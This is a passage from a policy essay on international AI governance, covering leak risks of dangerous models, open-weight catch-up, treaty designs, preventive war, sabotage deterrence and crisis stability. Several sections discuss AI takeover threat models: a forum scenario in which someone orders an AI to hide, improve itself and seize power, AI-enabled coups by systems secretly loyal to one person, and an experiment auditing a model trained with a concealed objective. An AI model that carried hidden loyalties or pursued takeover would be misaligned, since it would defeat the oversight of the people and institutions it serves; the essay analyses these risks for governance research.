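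Hirshleifer's result partly weakens the case for a treaty to provide a weakest-link good. He found that voluntary effort falls less short of the ideal for weakest-link goods than for goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, and that the shortfall is worst when only the best effort counts. A country that slackens on a weakest-link good lowers its own protection too, so it can't leave the work to others. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed the pattern in experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

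The country that values protection least still limits how much everyone gets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an effort of $x$ costs each of two countries $x^2/2$, and that each unit of shared protection, which equals the lower of their two efforts, is worth 4 to country A and 10 to country B. A won't go beyond an effort of 4, so B has no reason to either. Their combined net benefit would be greatest if both chose 7, but moving from 4 to 7 would leave A 4.5 worse off and B 13.5 better off. A would reject a treaty that only asked it to do more, though B could afford to pay it to accept. B could also help A lower its costs. *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2019) shows that lowering even one contributor's costs benefits all of them.

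### The chance of at least one leak

In a second invented example, twenty states have a dangerous model, and each has a 5% chance of leaking it in any year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$P=1-\prod_i (1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the risk in state $i$. For twenty states at 5%, this is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Other cases look like this:

| States with the model | Yearly risk in each | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
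| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 5% in all | 64% |
| 20 | 1% in ten, 5% in ten | 46% |
| 20 | 1% in all | 18% |
| 20 | 1% in nineteen, 50% in one | 59% |
| 3 | 5% in all | 14% |
| 3 | 1% in all | 3% |

A rule that covers half the states still helps here, so the weakest-link formula overstates the need for every state to take part. But the first ten states to improve lower the danger by 18 percentage points and the other ten lower it by 28, because a state's care helps more when the others are careful too. A state that acted alone would lower the danger by only 1.5 points, so it has little reason to go first, though it has a decent reason to promise to act if others do.

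The case of a single very careless state is much closer to Hirshleifer's minimum. With one state at 50%, the chance of a leak is 59% even if the other nineteen do everything right. In the limiting case, a developer publishes a model's weights on purpose, so $p_i$ is 1 and $P$ is 100%, whatever anyone else does.

If only three of the twenty states can train such a model, a rule needs to cover only those three. The number of countries a rule must cover therefore depends on how many have the capability, and that number grows. The risk of a leak also accumulates over time. Even if all twenty states kept their annual risk at 1%, the chance of a leak within five years would be 63%. Better security would mostly delay the model's spread, which is still useful if people use the time to prepare.

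### How quickly open models catch up

Epoch AI estimated that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones on an index that combines many benchmarks. It measured each day's lag from the last date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. The lag is six months if the open model must have the higher score. The real gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on benchmarks that aren't public, and companies don't always release their most capable closed models.

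AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models that were four to seven months older, a smaller gap than in 2025. It isn't clear that the gap is still closing. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, using a different measure. AISI also warns that its result can't predict whether open models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

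These figures suggest that a rule binding only the leading closed developers would hold back a given capability for about half a year. A software company can repair many flaws in that time, but a health service can't prepare for a new pathogen that quickly. After about six months, anyone can download a model with similar abilities and remove its safeguards. The model may also be cheap to run. By AISI's figures, one attempt at its 32-step simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, which got about as far.

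American policy currently leaves this gap open. According to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, the White House told companies in August that its voluntary testing framework would not cover open-weight models. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. The American and Chinese governments also both want open models to flourish. In July they joined 19 other Asia-Pacific economies in backing open-source AI with "strong security assurance", as quoted in The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC*.

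A rule about open weights would be unusually easy to check. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) points out that researchers anywhere can download a published model and test whether it meets a standard, without trusting a rival government. But they would discover a breach only once it was irreversible. An effective rule would have to require tests before publication, and other countries would then again have to trust the developer's government to run the tests honestly.

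Such a rule should also apply only above some level of danger, because open models are useful. Organisations can run them privately without sending data to a foreign company, and Hugging Face used one to investigate the attack on its systems.

### Four routes to wide coverage

A Security Council resolution is the quickest way to bind every country. Resolution 1540, on weapons in the hands of non-state groups, bound every UN member as soon as the Council adopted it. A similar resolution could oblige states to stop companies from publishing models above a certain level of biological or hacking ability. But Resolution 1540 requires only "appropriate effective" laws, and the committee that oversees it can't punish a state for having weak ones. States' efforts under it have been unequal, and the leak calculation depends only on those efforts.

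The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has almost the opposite design. Its recommendations aren't legally binding, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them. Assessors examine each country's laws and enforcement, and the task force publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses. Banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries with more suspicion, which raises costs across those countries' economies. This precedent complicates the case for a treaty, because it suggests that voluntary standards can spread almost everywhere if ignoring them does enough economic damage. For AI, the pressure would have to come from companies that sell chips or rent out computing power, so a developer that needs neither from abroad could ignore such a list.

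The binding Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, uses trade restrictions to attract members. Members had to stop importing the restricted chemicals from non-members, though they could exempt non-members that met the same limits. By 2009 every UN member had joined. Trade pressure wasn't the only reason countries joined, since the parties also paid for poorer countries to comply. Governments could similarly refuse AI services from countries without adequate safeguards. That would hurt companies that sell subscriptions, but it wouldn't stop criminals from downloading free models.

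A coalition that controls chips could act earlier, by preventing other countries from training dangerous models. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues on this basis that a treaty against superintelligence doesn't need every country. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, outsiders would find it nearly impossible to make the best chips, and their existing chips would wear out. Members would keep their own chips in monitored data centres so that outsiders couldn't rent them unnoticed. "Do-not-assist" rules would forbid members' citizens and companies to fund, teach or join prohibited research anywhere. Joining would give a country access to the coalition's computing power. Countries that stayed out would face import bans and, if they tried to build superintelligence anyway, sanctions, cyberattacks and finally the seizure or destruction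 of their hardware.

The MIRI team designed its proposal to prevent human extinction from AI that doesn't exist yet, and it works less well against the misuse of obedient AI. The level of ability an AI needs to help a terrorist stays roughly the same, while the hardware needed to reach it gets cheaper. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of the best models within a year. The MIRI team concedes that better algorithms could eventually cancel out the coalition's advantage in chips, though it expects this to take many years. For misuse the advantage would disappear sooner, and controlling chips does nothing about models that people have already downloaded. It would also be much harder to justify bombing a data centre over a model that might help hackers than over one expected to kill everyone.

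Existing chip controls appear to leak. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports an allegation by Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios that the Chinese company Moonshot used restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand and copied abilities from an American model by sending it huge numbers of queries. The MIRI plan requires China as a member, but the coalition now forming aims to protect AI supply networks from risks involving China. The United States and eight partners agreed to this in November, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

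### Whether obedient AI would spread until disaster

A bleaker argument from online AI safety forums assumes that alignment is solved. In its scenario, the first AI systems that match people at most tasks follow orders, but nobody uses one to stop others from building their own, because that would be risky and perhaps an act of war. More and more people therefore come to control such systems, and eventually one of them orders an AI to hide, improve itself and take over before anyone else does. If whoever strikes first wins, nobody can punish them afterwards, so people can't rely much on promises to cooperate.

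By the leak formula, if each holder has a 1% chance per year of giving such an order, disaster comes after about 34 years on average with three holders and after less than six with twenty. A nonproliferation rule that kept the number small would therefore delay disaster by decades on average, even if it couldn't make any holder more trustworthy.

But the argument holds only if attack is far easier than defence. Critics on the same forums replied that this is plausible for biology but much less so elsewhere. They also pointed out that if a first strike can defeat every rival, the first holder could have used the same power to prevent rivals from appearing, and that if the first holder is too weak for that, later ones may fail too. A defender can answer that the first holder may be able to act but unwilling to risk a war. That is a guess about how a few leaders would behave, so the argument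 shows that disaster is a serious possibility, but not that it is inevitable.

### A deal between Washington and Beijing

Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks two countries could solve most of the problem. In the Council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the "Singularity Delusion"*, he separates the risk of war between the superpowers from the risk that criminals and terrorists get powerful AI. During the Cold War, deterrence dealt with the first kind of risk and nonproliferation with the second. He complains that policymakers in Washington think only about the first.

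Under his proposal, both governments would review advanced models before release, much as regulators review medicines, and neither would allow open weights for the most dangerous ones. He would loosen American chip controls on China if that secured the deal. Other countries with a responsible AI safety institute would get their own switch to cut off users, so they wouldn't depend on one in the United States. He told The Wire China that everyone else would have to sign up, because no third country can build advanced AI independently.

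Two governments that gain enough from a public good may provide it even if nobody else helps. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) calls such states a "privileged group", but warns that they can also drive each other into a race if they act separately. Even without a treaty, Beijing might well restrict a powerful hacking tool for its own reasons, and one Chinese chief executive told Mallaby that he wasn't sure how long his company could keep publishing its models. But only a promise to another state would cover the case Mallaby raises, in which China bans such a model at home and still lets companies publish it abroad, where it would mainly harm others.

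Two of his friends disagree. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, thinks nuclear weapons are a poor analogy because everyone can recognise one, while a treaty would struggle to define unacceptable AI. A rule based on pre-release test results would avoid some of this difficulty, since nobody would have to judge what a model was for. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the White House, thinks China would cheat and that the controls will matter more as AI needs more computing power. The figures on China's lag don't settle that dispute, because they can't show how much further behind China will fall or how close it would be without the controls.

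Mallaby bases his view of Chinese attitudes on eight days of travel and about 30 conversations, and his own translator warned him that the Communist Party mostly wants to accelerate AI development. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Lee and Hedlin note in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the US government, so it would have little to share with China's government.

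### Great powers policing everyone else

Governments outside such a deal could object that the two strongest AI powers would be restricting others while exempting themselves. Precedents give them good reason to be suspicious. Resolution 1540 covers non-state groups and took no weapons from the UN Security Council's five permanent members, and several governments complained in 2004 that the Council was making law for the whole world. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force's assessors gave the United States the lowest rating on the transparency of company ownership, but the task force never put it on its lists of countries with weak controls against money laundering.

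A rule on security and publication would differ from these in that its duties would fall first on the countries that have dangerous models. Most states would have nothing to secure, but they would lose access to free, powerful models that no foreign government can switch off. For many poorer countries, these models are the only realistic way to have advanced AI of their own. Mallaby accepts that AI will concentrate power in the United States and China. A local off switch would do little to make up for this if an American company still owned the model.

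The objection is fully justified for what the two governments do themselves. A ban on publishing dangerous models would leave American and Chinese spies free to use them. Smaller countries could still benefit, since a hospital in Nairobi is safer if ransomware gangs can't download the best hacking tools, even if intelligence agencies have them. But a government that considers the bargain unfair can refuse to join and welcome developers who want to avoid the rules. The MIRI team worries about this because only a small number of researchers can advance frontier AI, so a few who moved could do a lot for a country outside the agreement. The two powers would therefore have a selfish reason to accept some inspection of their own companies if even one other country would otherwise reject the rules.

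## Preventing dominance by one state or one firm

Restricting the most capable AI to a few governments or companies protects people from criminals and terrorists, but not from those governments or companies. One that got far enough ahead might be able to dictate to everyone else, even if its AI worked exactly as intended.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals and keep doing so. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as *Counter considerations on AI arms races* notes. An ordinary lead is too small or too brief to have this effect. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't stop the Soviet Union from taking control of eastern Europe, and its monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

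The size of a country's lead in AI matters more than whether it builds superintelligence first. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American think tank IAPS, explains that the United States wouldn't automatically become dominant by developing superintelligence a week before China. China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI stays nearly as good. For an advantage to last, the leader must also be able to maintain or widen its lead, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) considers plausible once AI passes a certain point.

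### Why obedience makes dominance easier

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to seize power, but the special forces they were counting on refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Obedient AI systems in the same position would have attacked. With enough of them, a ruler could do without the soldiers, officials, engineers and spies whose cooperation he would otherwise have to win or force.

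Obedient AI is dangerous when someone has far more AI than everyone else, because they no longer need many willing people. If both sides have equally good AI, obedience doesn't favour the attacker, because the defender's AI will obey orders to resist.

### Routes to dominance for a state

Automated AI research is the most direct route to dominance by one state or firm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) imagines 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if all this work made AI progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A country three months ahead would then have a lead worth 30 months at the old pace. The paper argues that people would probably lose control of such a process, but if AI is controllable, the leader would keep what the process produces.

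A state could also become dominant through faster economic growth. If two economies start out equal and one grows by 30% a year while the other grows by 3%, the first is about ten times as large after ten years and can afford far more weapons. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* mentions this possibility alongside a sudden "wonder weapon" that could overwhelm any enemy system.

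Neither route is enough while a rival can answer an attack with nuclear weapons. In an interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and a colleague argue that even a state with a massive lead in AI can't fully impose its will on such a rival. To remove the threat of retaliation, the leading state would have to use AI to find every submarine and mobile launcher, disable the systems that control them, or make missile defence almost perfect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say a state that managed this would have a "strategic monopoly". They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue others but can't escape nuclear retaliation.

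The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any AI could deliver a strategic monopoly. In his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he points out that a disarming first strike requires thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and that nobody can rehearse it. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a country could retaliate from 200 places and an attacker had an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker would destroy all 200 only about 13% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each one.

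The chances might not be independent, because one cyberattack on the command network could disable many weapons at once. Fearon replies that governments can disconnect these systems from outside networks much more rigorously than they do now, and that the damage would probably be temporary. A threatened state could also use decoys, move its missile submarines to large inland lakes or hide nuclear devices in the enemy's territory. He admits that some of these countermeasures would be dangerous, but states could use them without a treaty, so he thinks fear of a rival's AI is a poor reason for extreme measures.

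Fearon's reasoning is persuasive for countries with nuclear weapons, but there are only nine. He accepts that AI could help an army take territory from a country without them. More than 180 countries are in that position, though some have nuclear-armed allies. But Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that even the most efficient route through prepared defences, which a very capable AI might find, would still take a lot of resources. A leading country with a much larger economy could perhaps supply them.

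Spies might also erode the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that with current security nobody can prevent a well-resourced state from stealing a model's weights. Skilled competitors can therefore catch up each time the leader improves. This argument is stronger if models are controllable, because a stolen model would obey a thief as readily as its owner. But a thief doesn't get the leader's chips. A leader with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of the same model, which might be enough to pull ahead again.

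A decisive advantage over every other country looks unlikely, but dominance over the countries without nuclear weapons looks much more achievable. Governments might not stay calm in either case, because they act on what they fear.

### Why a state might attack before it falls behind

A state that expects a rival to overtake it may want to fight while it can still win. But war destroys things that both sides want, so there should be a settlement they both prefer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies to AI two explanations that Fearon offered in 1995 for why states fight anyway. States may misjudge each other because they hide how strong or determined they are. They may also face a commitment problem, in which neither side can convincingly promise to honour the settlement later.

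Suppose states A and B will divide a prize worth 1 after a shift in power. If A fights now, it has even odds of winning the whole prize, but each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A.

B is about to make an AI breakthrough that will reduce A's odds of winning a war to 0.1. After that, fighting would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to A and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to B. B won't accept less than 0.8, so waiting gets A between 0 and 0.2, and A does better by attacking now.

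A and B would both prefer a deal in which B promises A 0.45 of the prize after the breakthrough and keeps 0.55, since each gets only 0.4 by fighting now. But after the breakthrough B could get 0.8 by fighting, so A has no reason to believe the promise.

If $p_0$ is A's chance of winning now, $p_1$ its chance after the shift and $c$ the cost of war to each side, attacking now beats any settlement A could get later when

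$$p_0-p_1>2c$$

With even odds now and a cost of 0.1, A's prospects are as follows:

| A's odds after the shift | A's share if it waits | Compared with 0.4 from fighting now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | At least as good |
| 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Depends on the bargain |
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Equal at best |
| 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 | Always worse |

In a war between nuclear powers, each side would lose far more than 0.1. If each expected to lose 0.4, fighting now would be worth only 0.1 to A, while waiting could be worth up to 0.5. Uncertainty about B's breakthrough also favours waiting. Suppose the loss from war is 0.1 again, and that A expects waiting to yield 0.1 if the breakthrough happens and 0.5 if it doesn't. Attacking is then better for A than waiting only if A thinks the breakthrough is more than 25% likely.

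Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over work that looks harmless. They expect leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, at least for now. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Karl Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, points out that China might be content to let the Americans go first and then copy them.

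The historical record is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. In the early 1960s, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mention, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but it didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

### Whether a treaty can supply the missing promise

A treaty in which state B promises to treat state A well after an AI breakthrough has the same defect as a private promise, because B can break it once nobody is strong enough to stop it. Legal responsibility for the breach means little to a state that has just become dominant.

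A treaty that limits the shift itself is more promising, because A can respond to a breach while the odds are still close to even. In the example, the treaty would have to keep A's odds from falling below 0.3. B could still get ahead, and both could keep improving their AI. But A has to notice a breach before its odds have fallen too far. A would probably have time if B were building an enormous data centre, but might have none if B had found a much better way to train models.

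Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it would never use such power to threaten their survival. They see one obstacle in the fact that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made overwhelmingly strong, and another in the fact that a government with good intentions may change its mind or lose office. They think making a believable promise would be very difficult if everyone were sure the United States was about to become dominant. They expect it to be easier in practice because rivals are unsure that dominance is possible or that the United States wants it, so a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent an attack.

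One proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the principles that govern how American models behave. If AI is controllable, this safeguard would be only as reliable as the people who can rewrite the principles. A more ambitious proposal is to make domination technically difficult or impossible, even for the United States. This would work better, but much of the technology it needs doesn't exist yet.

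### The Manhattan trap

Some Americans want a government project like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to build superintelligence before China does. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants both assumptions and argues that they make racing self-defeating. Rivals would have a reason to attack before the project succeeded. Losing control of a system that could defeat every army would be catastrophic, and even if people kept control, the few in charge could overthrow their own democracy.

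Katzke and Futerman also argue that if rivals can steal the project's results, they can keep pace and the race achieves little, but if they can't steal anything, they have more reason to attack.

They model the choice as a simple game with illustrative payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. In this "trust dilemma", each state wants to hold back as long as the other does. If $q$ is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint has an expected payoff of $10q$ and racing has one of $2q+(1-q)$. Restraint is better whenever $q$ is above 1/9, or about 11%, so even fairly weak inspections could keep an agreement going.

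But racing alone is worth only 2 partly because the winner might lose control of its AI. Controllable AI would make winning more attractive. If racing alone were worth 9, a state would hold back only if it were at least 50% sure that its rival would too. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

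Assuming that AI can be controlled therefore weakens the Manhattan trap considerably. The risks of war and of a coup at home remain, but a president who expected to control the system personally might not see a coup as a drawback.

A binding agreement could still be worth having in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would get a payoff of 10 if both kept it, compared with 1 if both raced. The agreement would need closer monitoring and real penalties, because trust alone would no longer stop either side from racing. A state that was confident of winning the race would probably refuse to join.

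Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than military AI in general, because it would need the largest data centres and no economy would depend on the system before it was built. They concede that inspection could become harder if developers learned to spread the work over many smaller sites.

### Sabotage instead of a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter each other from seeking dominance by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how this would work. Governments realise that a monopoly on superintelligence would bring dominance, so they watch each other's projects. If one government gets too close to a monopoly, the others disable its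 project with cyberattacks or, if necessary, missiles. Because every government expects this response, none tries to gain a monopoly.

If MAIM worked, a treaty against dominance would fail the third of the five conditions for a binding rule, because states could prevent the harm on their own. The main doubt is whether they could detect a rival's progress. AI Frontiers points out that satellites can count data centres but can't detect a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a capable model that required much less computing power than its American competitors. Progress could also come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, or in many laboratories at once.

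A government that missed a rival's breakthrough might end up at the rival's mercy, while one that mistook an ordinary cloud computing project for a bid for dominance might start a war. Spies who are watching a project can also steal from it, so monitoring meant to prevent conflict could speed up the race.

Other critics doubt that states would act at all. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. They cite *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, an essay Wildeford co-wrote, for their doubts about a war between nuclear powers. The formula for preventive war suggests a further problem. An attacker would lose less through sabotage than through war, which makes sabotage attractive but also means that a smaller shift in power would make an attack worthwhile.

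Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) isn't quite as mutual as its name suggests. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, presents MAIM to American readers as designed partly "to maintain strategic advantage". China has little reason to accept a system in which it gives up its bid for dominance while the United States keeps its lead.

Bombing another country's data centre would also normally violate the UN Charter's ban on force, since building a powerful AI isn't an armed attack. A treaty could replace the threat of bombing with limits, inspections and penalties that both sides accepted in advance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves want rivals to communicate, verify each other's activities and put data centres far from cities, which would mean negotiating most of what a treaty would contain.

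### The case for a benign leader

If one country is going to dominate, many people would prefer a democracy, but an enforceable treaty might keep either a democracy or an authoritarian state from dominating. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) argue that the United States should keep its lead and refuse formal constraints on its AI industry. They say authoritarian governments will break any agreement that threatens their security and will use the time to catch up. In their view, China would then shape the world's technology by its own values.

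The argument for letting a single leader dominate is stronger if AI is controllable, because the usual reply, that a race makes careless developers lose control of their systems, no longer works. A single strong leader could also stop dangerous models from spreading. Fewer holders would mean fewer possible leaks, and a leader with overwhelming power could enforce nonproliferation that would be hard to enforce by treaty. The American atomic monopoly at least shows that a country can have a huge lead without trying to conquer everyone else.

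A country that is benign when it takes the lead in AI may not stay benign. If each new government has a 95% chance of using its power well, the chance that 20 in a row do so is about 36%. Anyone who relies on a benign country to lead also has to assume that that country's checks on power will survive. Katzke and Futerman doubt this, because AI that gives a country a decisive advantage over others would give whoever controls it the same advantage over the rest of that country.

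Foreigners can also object that they can't vote the leader out, and that even kind treatment would depend entirely on its goodwill. Philosophers in the republican tradition regard such dependence as a loss of freedom, even if the leader is never cruel.

McBride and Thierer are right that a treaty without verification would hold back honest countries more than dishonest ones. But if each side could count the other's chips and leave the agreement when the other cheated, a democracy wouldn't have to trust anyone. Their argument is most convincing against limits on algorithms, which no one knows how to monitor well.

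### How one company could come to hold such power

Today even the largest AI company depends on a state. It has no army, and its government can arrest its executives and switch off its data centres. To escape this dependence, the company would have to gain control of the people or systems that could stop it.

A company seeking dominance could begin by automating research, keeping its best model for its own staff while selling weaker ones. It could then supply AI to the ministries, police forces, banks and armies that a state relies on. If those systems were secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, he could one day order them to disobey everyone else. The systems would still be controllable in the strict sense, because they would do what their real operator wanted, but the government would have been wrong about who that operator was.

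Fearon cites a 2025 report on this danger, *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought. It describes a kind of coup that nobody has carried out. A company leader, head of state or military officer might create an AI workforce that is openly or secretly loyal to one person, and that workforce might also control armies of robots and drones.

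The leading companies are currently too close together for one of them to dominate. Claude Mythos Preview's lead in hacking didn't last long, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. The American military has also spread its purchases. Patell and Guest note that it awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million.

These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company can keep a better one to itself. A lead of a few months would also matter much more if AI were doing most of the research. The close race is therefore good evidence that no company dominates now, but weak evidence about whether one would then.

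### Why competition law stops at borders

Competition laws generally prohibit a company from abusing a dominant position or gaining one unfairly, but usually not from gaining one with a better product. A company that automated its research and kept the results in-house might become dominant without merging with anyone, fixing prices or excluding competitors.

Each authority's power is also mostly limited to its own market, though it can act against foreign companies that do business there. In 2001, for example, the European Commission blocked a merger between General Electric and Honeywell, two American companies, after the American authorities had approved it. But the Commission can't send inspectors into a data centre in Texas or order an American company to split up if the US government objects. A country with a small market has even less influence, because companies can simply leave.

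The home government may well object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's global dominance earns its home country 10 from sales abroad but costs consumers there 4 and foreigners 30. The home country gains 6, so its government may protect the company even though the world as a whole loses 24. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, President Trump threatened trade retaliation.

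Governments have never agreed on a worldwide competition treaty. Members of the World Trade Organization dropped the subject from their negotiations in 2004. Competition authorities now cooperate through a network whose recommendations aren't binding. The European Union is the main exception. Its members have accepted common competition rules that the Commission and a shared court can enforce, but they also share a market and a large body of other law.

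Rivals may see little difference between a dominant company and a dominant state. According to Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as a sign of American state power. A Chinese government that thinks this way won't be reassured if a private company owns the most powerful AI in the world.

### Duties that would limit exclusive control

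A treaty could require governments to license the most capable AI systems. Developers would need permission before training or using one, and would have to show who could give it instructions. Setting the same conditions in every participating country would stop companies from moving between them to find weaker rules. But a ruler could refuse a licence until the company made its models loyal to him, so the licensing authority would need to be independent of the head of government. International law can require that independence but can't easily guarantee it.

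Auditors could also look for hidden loyalties. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers trained a model to have a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only use the model from outside, failed. So audits can work, but they seem to need the kind of access that companies and governments are most reluctant to give foreigners. A secret loyalty planted by a skilled developer might be harder to find than one planted for an experiment.

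Large buyers can demand audits without a treaty. The American military can refuse to buy a system that it hasn't been allowed to inspect, and can use several suppliers so that no one company's products could take over on their own. A small country like Barbados has less bargaining power. If international law obliged the developer's government to arrange independent audits of exported systems, Barbados would get protection that it couldn't negotiate for itself.

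An access obligation would require a leading developer to let others use models as good as the ones it uses internally. This addresses the gap directly, because rivals and smaller countries would stay closer to the leader. It also conflicts with nonproliferation if the same models can help people make weapons. A workable version would give access to vetted governments and institutions through the developer's own servers, with safeguards in place. The developer could still cut them off in a crisis, though, so they would remain dependent on it. (Sharing the economic gains from AI might also reassure rivals, but that is a different kind of bargain.)

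Governments could also prohibit any one person from having the final say over a very powerful system. Controllability helps here, because a system that obeys a group of officials from different institutions will act only with their joint approval, and no single official can persuade it to make an exception. However, whoever physically controls the computers could get around this safeguard by installing a different version of the system.

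Between states, the nearest equivalent is a limit on each country's share of AI computing power. The Washington Naval Treaty fixed the ratio between fleets, and a similar agreement could stop either the United States or China from having more than, say, one and a half times as many AI chips as the other. Neither would have to stop improving its models. Chips are relatively easy to count, so the agreement has a reasonable chance of being enforceable. But it wouldn't stop a country from gaining a lead through better algorithms, and a country that already had many more chips than its rival would have to give up that advantage.

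### Whether domestic law would do as well

A government has a strong reason to stop a company from overthrowing it. It can require licences and audits, and spread its military purchases across several suppliers, without an international agreement. A coup in a country with little AI would mostly harm that country's own citizens. For much of the danger from companies, then, the case for a binding international rule fails the second or third of the five conditions, because the harm doesn't cross borders or domestic law can prevent it.

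Domestic law is a weaker safeguard if the plotter is the head of government, who may control the agencies that are supposed to enforce it. If that country leads the world in AI, everyone else has a stake in the outcome. The African Union's founding treaty already bars governments that take power unconstitutionally from taking part in its activities. The union suspended Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after coups between 2020 and 2023, but soldiers stayed in power for years in all three. Suspension would be an even weaker threat to a ruler with the world's best AI, so an international rule would have to work before the coup, by requiring audits and divided control while other institutions could still insist on them.

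Domestic law offers foreigners almost no protection against dominance by a state, because the state that benefits also makes the law. Only an obligation to other states could limit that state. The best candidate for a binding rule against such dominance is therefore a verified limit on the gap between the leading powers. The case for this limit holds even if AI will reliably obey, but the leading country would have to be willing to sign before it knows whether it will win.

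## Military competition between states whose AI obeys them

A limit that kept the leading powers roughly level would stop either from dominating the other, but evenly matched powers can still go to war. Even if every military AI system obeyed perfectly, AI could make war more likely by giving each side more to gain from striking first, or less time to find out whether the other is about to strike.

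### Crisis stability

Crisis stability means that neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first. It concerns the next few hours or days, whereas a state that starts a preventive war fears where the balance of power will be in a few years.

In an invented example, two armed rivals are in a standoff. A side that strikes loses 60 whatever the rival does, because even a successful attacker suffers retaliation. A side that waits loses nothing if the rival also waits, and 100 if the rival strikes. If a side puts the chance of an attack at $q$, it expects to lose $100q$ by waiting, so it strikes if $q$ is above 60%.

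Suppose AI now helps each side destroy more of the other's weapons before they can be fired. Retaliation does less damage, so the loss from striking falls to 20, and a side strikes if it thinks an attack is more than 20% likely. Although neither government has become more aggressive, each knows that the other has more to gain from going first, which is a reason to raise its estimate of $q$. A government that used to put the chance of an attack at 15% may now put it at 25%, which is above the 20% threshold for striking.

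If $S$ is the cost of striking and $W$ is the cost of waiting and then suffering an attack, a side strikes when

$$q>\frac{S}{W}$$

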